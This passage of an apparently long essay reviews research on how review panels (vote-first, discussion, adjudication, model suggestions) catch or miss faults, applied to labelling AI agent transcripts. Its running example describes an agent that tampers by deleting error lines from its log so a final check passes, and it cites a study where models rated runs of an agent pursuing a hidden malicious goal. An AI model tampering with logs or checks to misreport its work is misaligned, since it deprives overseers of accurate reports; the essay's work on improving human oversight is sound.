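An experiment with language models suggests that a private second judgment keeps what the group gained from discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three to estimate the number of disks in a jar. Seeing each other's numbers made the models more accurate, and exchanging short messages helped more. For all 14 jars, their private answers after the conversation were at least as accurate as the group's agreed answer.

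The same researchers also had the models rate 25 recorded runs in which an agent was pursuing a hidden malicious goal. A group's agreed rating was closer to the truth than the average of its members' first ratings. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the tasks where the researchers tested them. It's unclear how far these results apply to people. The models discussed every item, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if they discussed only the contested ones.

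### Vague items and real disputes

Reviewers can give different answers because the item is vague or because they hold different views, and discussion suits only the second problem. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure based on this distinction. It uses "ambiguity" for cases where individual reviewers are unsure, often because the item lacks context, and "disagreement" for cases where reviewers favour different answers.

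Each person marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point, so that ambiguity and disagreement could be measured at once. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same width would. On a scale from 0 to 1, two reviewers who both mark 0.1 to 0.9 find the item ambiguous but don't disagree. If one marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.7 to 0.8, they disagree, though neither is very unsure.

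Ambiguous items get more context, such as the comment that an online comment was replying to. Disputed items go to two or three people, who discuss them and must produce a guideline for future reviewers rather than a verdict. One group, for example, proposed that "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the items with the original instructions, with added context, or with the new guidelines. Context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments.

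A tenth of 50 is only five items, and the five most extreme scores will usually be less extreme when measured again, just by chance. But at least part of the effect looks real, because chance would also have lowered the scores when the treatment didn't match the problem, and Chen and Zhang found no significant reduction from giving context to disputed items or guidelines to ambiguous ones.

The guidelines had no significant effect across all 50 items in either task. On the disputed word pairs, they made people less sure of their own ratings, perhaps by giving them more to consider. Chen and Zhang then simulated the full procedure, treating only the items that scored highest for ambiguity or disagreement. The averages for both fell, but not significantly. This gives some support for choosing items carefully, but less than the headline percentages suggest.

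The study also didn't measure whether the ratings became more correct. A bad guideline can make everyone agree on the wrong answer. Guidelines can also set standards, such as a rule that comments about policies don't count as toxic, and a company may not want two crowd workers to make that decision. But writing guidelines is a good use of discussion, because a rule such as "deleting error lines counts as tampering even if the final check passes" could settle hundreds of transcripts, while a verdict settles only one.

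### Third readers and group review

Teams that label AI behaviour often use adjudication, where a third person rules on disputed cases, because it takes less effort than group discussion. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate smartphones, for example on whether they would pay for a subscription without asking. Two experts separately labelled a sample of the agents' proposed actions as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful, without seeing each other's labels, the automatic scores or the models' names. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones, so they disagreed on about 28 of the 198. A third expert then ruled on the cases flagged for adjudication.

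On a yes-or-no question, asking a third expert only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as asking three every time, because a third vote can't change the result when two already agree. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, and the team needs an average of 2.18 readings per item instead of three. But the third expert may not know the first two's reasons unless the team passes them on. If the first two disagree about standards, the third expert's preference decides the verdict.

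For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had three annotators per language label 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish as toxic or not. The annotators first labelled the clips alone, spending 30 to 45 seconds on each. Still working alone, they then reviewed the majority's answers and flagged any they couldn't accept. Finally, each language group met to discuss the flagged clips, and whoever had flagged a clip explained why.

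All three annotators had agreed on only 66% of the clips, but they flagged 7% for discussion, so the individual review saved them from discussing most of the splits. Some annotators may have noticed their own mistakes, while others may have given in because they were outvoted, and the figures don't show which was more common. The step would be hard for someone like Mara, who would see that four colleagues had cleared the agent and have to decide whether to call a meeting.

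Discussion did not settle every clip. In the final labels, eight had no consensus and 40 were marked "cannot say", including one where nobody could tell whether an insult was a joke. A clip missing its context needs a longer recording, as Chen and Zhang's distinction would suggest.

Automated evaluations have begun to use this method too. In Bousetouane's *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), several model "jurors" score an agent's transcript and vote again only if they disagree.

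### What it costs

If five reviewers each spend four minutes on each of 1,000 items, they need 333 hours between them. A ten-minute discussion of every item takes another 833 hours, because all five have to attend. If they discuss only the 15% of items that are contested, the discussions take 125 hours.

| Procedure for 1,000 items | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|
| Five separate votes | 333 |
| Votes, then discussion of every item | 1,167 |
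| Votes, then discussion of a contested 15% | 458 |
| The same, with a one-minute private second vote on contested items | 471 |

Chen and Zhang paid crowd workers $20 an hour for discussion sessions. At that rate, discussion would cost about $16,700 for all the items and $2,500 for only the contested ones. Hiring experts would cost far more.

A contested share of 15% is realistic for some work. Tang and colleagues' two experts disagreed on 14% of their sample, and a breast clinic in Bath took 395 of 2,673 mammograms, or 15%, to a weekly meeting (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2022, *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*). But Bell and colleagues' annotators split on 34% of clips. In the example of five reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, they split on 41% of items. Discussing every split then adds 341 hours, which doubles the time compared with voting alone.

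These hours also exclude the work of bringing people back to discuss contested items. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists the extra cost of repeated rounds and the risk of panellists dropping out as drawbacks of the Delphi method. Saving contested items for a weekly meeting would help, but 150 ten-minute discussions would still take 25 hours.

### Items that nobody contests

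The procedure's main weakness is that reviewers never discuss an item on which they all make the same mistake. In the earlier example, where each of five reviewers had a 20% chance of noticing deleted log lines, all five will miss them 33% of the time, so the vote will be unanimous and they won't discuss the transcript. With two reviewers and an adjudicator, both reviewers will miss them 64% of the time. These percentages are higher if reviewers tend to miss the same things.

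Breast screening gives an idea of what can be missed when judges agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, where two readers judge each mammogram separately before a consensus procedure. The readers had disagreed on 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found (23%), so disputed cases are well worth a second look. But doctors found another 911 cancers between screenings, and both readers had passed 735 of those women (81%). Some of these tumours were probably not yet visible at screening, so we can't count them all as mistakes. But discussing only the split readings could not have caught any that both readers missed.

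Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, even on simple factual questions. Dalkey found that groups' average error rose steadily with the spread of their answers, but on individual questions the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26. Groups were therefore far off on many questions where people gave similar answers.

One remedy is to discuss a random sample of the agreed items too. The Bath clinic does something similar by discussing every mammogram that either reader wanted to follow up, including those on which both agreed. Of the 395 women whose mammograms it discussed, 183 didn't need further assessment after all. This checks for shared false alarms, but to find shared misses, the clinic would also have to discuss mammograms that both readers had passed.

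Discussing a random 5% of 850 agreed transcripts would take about 36 hours. If 17 of the 850 contained tampering that every voter had missed, the sample of 43 would have a 59% chance of including at least one. The group would still have to notice the tampering. Five people who all skimmed step 412 may just tell each other that the agent's report looked fine. It might help if they imagined that their verdict had turned out badly, as Nicholson and colleagues' groups did.

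It would probably be better to give the sampled items to a fresh reviewer with more time and different tools, and to call a meeting only if that person finds something. Reviewing 43 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 14 hours. Even if the reviewer missed nothing and found no faults, as many as about 55 of the 850 transcripts could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. The sample is more useful if the reviewer finds a fault, because the developer can then search the other agreed transcripts for faults of the same kind.

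## Whether discussion spreads the majority's mistakes

When reviewers vote first and then discuss the contested items, most discussions start with a majority on one side. Discussion may persuade the minority to switch, which corrects mistakes if the majority is right but can also win over the one person who noticed a fault the others missed. The danger is herding, which means moving towards an opinion because other people hold it rather than because of a reason they gave. The evidence below comes from general-knowledge quizzes, drug regulation and the peer review of scientific papers, so none of it applies directly to AI.

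### Three routes to herding

People may follow a group because they think the others know something. If four colleagues clear the database agent, Mara could reasonably wonder whether she misread the log. People may also follow because they feel uncomfortable standing apart, even when they still believe they are right. *A normative theory of luck* calls the first kind of social influence informational and the second normative. The standard example of normative influence is Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, which showed that people may agree with a group's strikingly wrong answer even when they clearly understand that it is wrong, as described in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020). Hiding names can make it easier to disagree, but people may still reason that four people are more likely to be right than one.

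The third route, which economists call an information cascade, can occur without social pressure when reviewers give their verdicts in turn. Suppose they are judging an agent that did tamper with its log. Half of all agents tamper, and each reviewer's own reading points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two readings happen to point to "clean", and both reviewers say so. The third reviewer's reading points to "tampered", but that is one piece of evidence against two of equal strength, so the sensible verdict is "clean". The fourth reviewer learns nothing from that verdict, because the third would have said "clean" after either reading, and so is in the same position. Every later reviewer also says "clean", and the group never learns what their own readings showed.

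A cascade does little harm in a small panel but stops a large one from improving. The figures below assume that reviewers follow their own reading when the earlier votes exactly offset it.

| Reviewers | Correct majority, separate votes | Correct majority, votes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 84.5% |

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when people vote in sequence. Five people voting separately are unanimous on 17% of items, and they are wrong on 1.4% of those. Five people voting in sequence are unanimous whenever the first two agree, which happens on 58% of items, and they are wrong on 15.5% of those.

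Cascades mostly suppress weak evidence. If Mara's own reading makes her 95% sure of tampering, two earlier votes for "clean" should lower her confidence only to 78%, so she should still dissent. If she can point to step 412, the others can check it themselves instead of inferring what she saw from her vote.

### Narrower opinions and surer people

People's answers can converge when they see each other's answers, even if they don't talk or answer in a fixed order. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average after each round on two, and every individual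 estimate on the other two. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing.

Estimates converged strongly when students could see each other's answers, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. Lorenz and colleagues found that its error fell slightly, mostly among students who saw the average. They attribute this to the questions they used, on which most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. Switzerland's population density, for example, was 184 people per square kilometre, but the median first guess was 130 and the plain average was 2,644. Showing students the inflated average pulled their low guesses up towards the truth.

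The students also became more confident, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. An observer trying to enclose the true value had to include about one more estimate on each side than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. Anyone who used the range of estimates to judge the uncertainty would therefore have been misled.

The word "undermine" in the paper's title is stronger than these results, since the group's error did not grow. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that individual students had become more accurate. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

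(error of the average)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 50 and two people guess 30 and 80. Their average is 55, with a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650, and the variance of their guesses is 625. If each sees the other's guess and both switch to 55, the variance falls to zero and the average individual squared error drops to 25, but the squared error of their average is still 25. Other experiments support Farrell's finding that individuals become more accurate. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six participants estimated proportions. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' estimates, and then to 9.8.

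In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accepted that individuals improve but warned of "collective tunnel vision". The two guesses also show this. At first they lay on either side of the truth, and a manager could see that the answer was very uncertain. Afterwards both people agreed on 55, and the truth lay outside their range.

Farrell's point matters most to a company that will use one reviewer's label, because that reviewer does better after seeing what others think. A company that combines five labels already benefits from averaging, so it gains little from letting reviewers influence each other, and it loses the spread in labels that would have been a sign of possible mistakes. This doesn't hold in every case. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with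 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of influence on a group's accuracy depends on the combination of how far a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed.

### The crowd classification problem

Reviewers of AI behaviour often have to answer yes or no, which changes how their views can converge. Five people with different numerical estimates can all move to the average. But if five people split three to two on whether an agent tampered with a log, none of them can vote "60% yes", so they can only converge on yes or on no. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) argue in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that groups will usually converge on the initial majority's answer, whether or not it is correct.

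Their first model covers people who see only each other's votes. In each round, a person in the majority switches sides with probability a, and a person in the minority switches with probability b. If m is the majority's share, a fraction m × a of the group leaves the majority and a fraction (1 − m) × b joins it. The two flows balance when

m = b/(a + b)

If 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority switch sides each round, the majority settles at 86% of the group. A 60% majority will grow to that size whether it is right or wrong, because the switching rates are the same in both cases.

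The minority can win only if its average member has more than m/(1 − m) times the influence of the average majority member, where m is the majority's share of the group. In a group split 60 to 40, that ratio is 1.5. Mara faces four colleagues, so she needs more than four times their average influence.

In the second model, people exchange numerical estimates before voting. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the group's estimates, then votes according to which side of a threshold it falls on. The starting median is on the initial majority's side of the threshold, and everyone ends up with the same consensus estimate. The majority therefore grows unless the threshold lies between the starting median and the consensus. Again, the result does not depend on which side is correct.

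The average estimate can improve while the vote gets worse. In the paper's example, a team can buy a database for $100,000 or build one for less, but the team doesn't know what building would cost. The correct vote is "build". After a discussion, the team's average estimate of the cost of building falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but the share voting to buy rises from 60% to 80%. The estimates below are invented to match those figures.

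| | Ten estimates, in thousands of dollars | Average | Votes for "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 70, 90, 95, 120, 140, 150, 180, 200, 220 | 132.5 | 6 |
| After | 80, 85, 105, 105, 120, 125, 130, 140, 150, 160 | 120 | 8 |

The people with the highest estimates lowered them a lot, which improved the average, but their estimates stayed above 100, so their votes didn't change. Two people with estimates just below 100 raised them by 10 and 15, which switched both their votes to the wrong side.

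### What happened when people saw each other's votes

Becker and colleagues tested the first model in a preregistered online experiment with 60 groups of 20 people. Each group answered one question with two options, for example whether the share of Americans who think science and technology improve our lives is above or below 60%. People voted alone, saw a list of the others' votes and a tally, voted again, and repeated the process once. They earned money for correct answers.

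| Group's first vote | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right (33 groups) | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Mostly wrong (26 groups) | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Evenly split (1 group) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Groups that started mostly right gained 9.3 percentage points of accuracy on average, and groups that started mostly wrong lost 6.3. One group began with 53% of its votes on the wrong side and ended with 74%. People who were wrong changed their votes more often than people who were right (21% versus 13%). In estimation tasks that tendency is enough to improve a group's average, but here groups with a wrong majority still became less accurate on average.

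Three of the four groups that improved despite a wrong majority were answering the same question, about Coca-Cola's market value. Becker and colleagues suspect that participants had time to look up the answer. This is only an after-the-fact explanation, but it fits the idea that a wrong majority is more likely to shrink when people get new evidence than when they only count votes.

Becker and colleagues tested the second model on data from three earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich, in which people had exchanged numerical estimates. The participants had never voted, so the researchers worked out how they would have voted at 99 different thresholds. The model correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the experiment. In one group, 74% would have wrongly said that a meal had fewer than 600 calories. After they saw each other's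 estimates, that share rose to 84%, even though their average estimate had moved from 435 to 466, closer to the true figure of 729.

One of the three experiments also let people chat freely and see how confident the others were, and the model fitted its results nearly as well as those of the other two. This is the most worrying result for discussion. But people guessing a quantity they can't look up have few arguments that would settle the question, whereas a reviewer who has found deleted log lines has a very good argument. Becker and colleagues accept that evidence or argument can let a minority overturn a majority, but they expect this to be rare and cite an analysis of jury deliberations in which the majority usually prevailed.

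### Verdicts and suspicion scores

Becker and colleagues recommend against voting when a group wants to be accurate, and advise groups that have to vote to do so independently. The case against voting is a little weaker than it sounds, because if discussion enlarges a majority that was already wrong, a majority vote gives the same wrong verdict as it would have before. But the group loses the narrow margin that would have marked the item for a second look.

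Suspicion scores keep more of this information. In the database example, the five reviewers put the probability of tampering at 95%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, an average of 28%. Suppose they talk until everyone says 28%. If the company escalates transcripts above 50%, a four-to-one vote to clear the agent becomes unanimous. If it escalates above 25%, a four-to-one vote against escalation becomes a unanimous vote for it, because the threshold lies between the starting median of 10% and the consensus of 28%. The final votes would be unanimous in opposite directions depending on the threshold, but the average score would be 28% before and after the discussion in both cases.

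An average of 28% would still clear the agent at the 50% threshold, and once the scores have converged, they no longer show that one reviewer was nearly certain. The developer should therefore check the highest score from before the discussion as well as the average. Scores are also less natural for questions of standard. Reviewers can estimate the probability that an agent deleted a file, but it's harder to say what a 30% chance that a reply is too blunt would mean.

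### Votes in sequence at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, committee members announced and explained their votes one after another. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting because it was worried about herding, and nearly all committees have since voted by pressing buttons and explained their votes afterwards. The votes stayed public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) note in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, so members still faced the pressure of having their names attached to their votes.

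Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how much members had herded. They fitted a statistical model of how members vote to 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. About half of the members seemed willing to take earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of sequential votes differed from what the member would have chosen alone. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be influenced (55% against 38%). Even so, the model implies that committees were less reliable under sequential voting, because the first few votes occasionally led a series of later members to vote the wrong way. These percentages depend on the model, since nobody can observe how a member would have voted without hearing the others.

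In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou also studied the discussions, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, with 1,091 votes. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. After adjusting for differences in products, questions and committee members, they estimate a smaller fall, to 32%.

Chan and Markou argue that more than half of this fall came from better discussion rather than from less herding. They measured the range of meaning in the words spoken at each meeting and found that it was wider after 2007. Members also directed more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. The proposed reason is that people who expect to hear others' votes before casting their own can put less effort into the discussion, while people who must all vote at the same moment have to find out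 beforehand what the others know. If this is right, hiding the votes also improves the exchange of reasons.

The committees' advice may also have improved. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 (8.6%) from before the change later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) from after it. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious safety warning, 14 of 43 (32.6%) from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 (8.8%) from after it. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, so they had not simply become stricter.

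Problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not. Every committee changed its procedure at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. Differences in how complicated the drugs were could also explain the link between wider discussion and fewer unanimous votes. Chan and Markou controlled for several signs of difficulty, but they couldn't randomise which drugs got a wide-ranging discussion.

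A smaller study of one FDA device panel fits the cascade explanation less well. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee (2013) examined the panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the losing minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. In a simple cascade, late voters join the majority. Early speakers may instead have shaped the panel's view, and the last ones spoke too late to change it. But the study covered only meetings with a split vote, so it would have missed any cascade that led to a unanimous vote.

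### A randomised trial in peer review

Stelmakh and colleagues ran an experiment during the reviewing for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers had written their reviews separately and could then read each other's. For 755 papers, picked at random, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. They reversed the order for the other 789. None of the reviewers knew about the experiment.

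Enough reviewers followed the requests that the two groups had clearly different openers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewer who opened the discussion had given the paper 4.03 on average in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding behind the first speaker should have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval is consistent with a favourable opening raising the acceptance rate by at most about one percentage point. Because many reviewers ignored the request, the effect of actually changing the opener could be two or three times that, but it would still be small.

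Scores did converge, with the spread among a paper's reviewers falling by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score barely moved. Reviewers who opened the discussion with a favourable view lowered their scores slightly, those who opened with an unfavourable view raised theirs, and the other reviewers moved the opposite way. Reviewers seem to have moved towards the middle of the opinions they had read beforehand, regardless of who spoke first.

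The trial is good evidence that the first speaker has little influence when everyone has already written down a view and read the others'. It doesn't show whether discussion spreads a majority's mistakes, because every paper was open to discussion and nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. On that question, Stelmakh and colleagues cite Hofer and colleagues (2000), who studied doctors reviewing the quality of hospital care. After discussion, the two reviewers in a pair agreed more with each other, but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led them to the right answer, different pairs should have moved closer together too.

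### Remedies that people have tried

Reviewers can be influenced by their colleagues' reasons or by how many colleagues hold a view, and a developer can keep much of the first influence while reducing the second. Chan and Markou advise groups to share information but hold back judgments, and Becker and colleagues similarly suggest discussing facts without evaluating them. Sharing information before judgments also helped groups with hidden profiles. A panel could also ask each reviewer who changes their mind to name the step in the argument that persuaded them. If several can name only their colleagues' opinions, the developer should give more weight to the first votes.

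Voting privately first doesn't stop people from influencing each other later. Everyone in the Zurich experiment and in Becker and colleagues' experiment answered alone first, and their opinions still converged. The peer reviewers also wrote down their views first, which may be why the opening speaker had so little influence, but the trial had no comparison group that skipped this step.

Anonymity has a similar limit. The students in Zurich sat in cubicles, knew nothing about whose estimates they saw, and followed them anyway.

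The order of speaking seems to matter less than who chooses to speak. Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a discussion predicted the group's decision better than its members' prior opinions did. Stelmakh and colleagues describe one of these studies, Weisband (1992), in which people picked at random to go first had much less influence than volunteers. The groups knew that the choice was random, which may have made them less deferential. Picking the first speaker at random is easy and stops the most assertive person from opening every discussion, but the peer-review trial suggests that it would help little on a panel whose members have already written down their first opinions.

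Simultaneous final votes have the best support from real decisions, although the FDA evidence is a before-and-after comparison. Whether to announce a tally before the discussion is less well studied. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* describes an experiment in which people followed the average of others' estimates substantially more than a list of the same estimates. In the Zurich experiment, too, the truth ended up further from the centre of the students' estimates when they saw only the average. If reviewers must see others' judgements before they talk, separate scores with reasons attached are therefore probably safer than a tally such as "four to one" or an average such as "28%", though neither experiment tested a group that was about to discuss a verdict.

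A developer can also learn from which reviewers resist changing their votes. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) propose that groups use differences in how readily members give way. This fits the finding that people with the right answer changed their votes less often. But Becker and colleagues warn that on some yes-or-no questions, the people who are wrong are more confident. If one reviewer holds out against four others, the developer therefore has a reason to check the log before deciding whether to overrule the four.

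## Whether reviewers follow a model's suggestion, alone and in groups

Many labelling tools show reviewers a model's label, summary or critique before they judge. If all five members of a panel see the same suggestion, it can pull them all towards the same mistake. Psychologists call it anchoring when people's judgment shifts towards an answer they saw first. The AI agents in conversational swarms raise the same problem, because one model words the arguments that reach every room.

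Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The company then starts showing them a model's suggestion before they judge. Each reviewer adopts the suggestion 60% of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise judges as before.

| What reviewers see first | One reviewer is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 94.2% |
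| Suggestion from a model that is right 85% of the time | 83% | 87.5% |
| Suggestion from a model that is right 95% of the time | 89% | 95.5% |

The weaker model's suggestions make each reviewer more accurate but the panel less accurate. When the model is wrong, each reviewer is right only 32% of the time, and the majority only 19%. This panel gains from suggestions only if the model is right more than about 93% of the time. That threshold falls towards 80% if the reviewers would have made the same mistakes without suggestions, because their judgments were then less independent to begin with.

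### Labels that drift towards the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether people follow a model's suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust or fear of catching the virus. Five workers labelled each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. The other workers saw themes picked by GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or an answer form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

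Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the form. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, had a weaker but still large effect, with a majority choosing 65% of them.

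The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. The majority found 4 quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data in the control group, and 19 among workers who saw the plain list.

Researchers often test a model against the majority's labels, and here the suggestions made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so its score rose because the workers' labels had moved closer to them. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

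The experiment doesn't show whether the labels got worse. Many of the quotes had several defensible answers, and some workers may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out a theme they had missed. But the score of 0.79 can't be evidence that the labels improved, because it partly measures how readily people accept suggestions.

Other common signs of quality would also mislead a developer. Workers agreed with each other more because they had all seen the same list. They also felt more confident, which would distort a confidence-weighted vote, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before. They took longer too, averaging 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

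These were crowd workers doing an ambiguous task, and experts might be less likely to follow a model's suggestions. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on trained judges. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, evaluates search technology, and this track tested systems that answer questions with citations. The judges decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on another 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. Their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of sentences when they worked from scratch and 72.1% when they saw its label first.

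The topics were different, so some of this gap may have nothing to do with anchoring. The judges also kept overruling the model when they disagreed strongly. GPT-4o rated a sentence fully supported and the judge rated it unsupported in 5.9% of cases when judges labelled from scratch, and in 6.3% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Mostly the smaller disagreements became rarer. For example, cases where GPT-4o labelled a sentence partially supported and the judge labelled it unsupported fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. This suggests that the model's label influences judges most on close calls.

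Accepting the model's label may often have been the right choice. An independent person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For sentences first judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. For the edited labels, the figures were 52% and 37%. Some of the original judges had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. Because the check covered only disagreements, it missed any GPT-4o errors that the judge accepted, which are the errors anchoring would produce.

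### Groups that lean on the model

Discussion could help if one group member noticed that the model was wrong and told the others. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* Participants read a defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm, then decided whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Of the participants, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to reach a consensus in a chat room.

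| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed both good and bad advice more often than individuals did, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. At these rates, groups are more accurate than individuals whenever the model is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the profiles in the pool, and with a better model the groups would have been clearly more accurate. But a company that uses people to catch a model's mistakes cares most about the cases where the model is wrong, and in those cases groups overruled it 32% of the time, compared with 47% for individuals.

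Majorities forming within groups could explain part of the increase, though probably a small part, since a vote exaggerates whatever most people lean towards. If three people each independently followed wrong advice 53% of the time, a majority of them would follow it about 54% of the time, well short of 68%. This estimate is rough because some cases were more misleading than others and many groups had only two members.

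The chat logs suggest other reasons. Some groups opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the model, so its answer became the starting point for the discussion. Members also cited it to support their own views. When they couldn't agree, some used it to break the tie, as in "let's just go with the machine." They probably needed a tiebreaker largely because they had to reach a consensus and couldn't record a split. No groups voted privately after talking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having to agree.

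Talking did have some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the model, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members weighed the defendants' characteristics differently relied less on the model, but they were no more accurate.

### A second opinion from a colleague

A company could show each reviewer one colleague's opinion next to the model's, without arranging a discussion. Lu, Wang and Yin tried this in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in three preregistered experiments where online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI model was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw an answer from an earlier worker who had judged the review without the model's help.

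The second opinion made people less likely to follow the model both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A colleague's disagreement lowered people's reliance on the model in both cases, so they were treating disagreement as a general reason for doubt and had little success working out who was right. In the second experiment, with 516 people, it hardly mattered whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. Two of the four groups that received second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the model's answer.

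Some of these second opinions were poor advice. The colleagues who disagreed most with the model matched its answer on only about 30% of the reviews, or 6 of 20. Since the model was right on 15, these colleagues could each be right on 11 at most. Participants also rushed. The median person in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews ran to at least 5,600 words, so most people can't have read them properly. The results may apply to hurried labellers, but they are weak evidence about reviewers who have studied a transcript.

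The third experiment had 336 participants, and those offered second opinions from colleagues saw one only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once followed the model's wrong answers less often without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the model. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Lu et al. compared them with similar people in the control group, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A reviewer who asks for help on a doubtful item probably gains more than one who gets a second opinion on everything, but one who has overlooked the deleted log lines has no reason to ask.

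### Three or five models that agree

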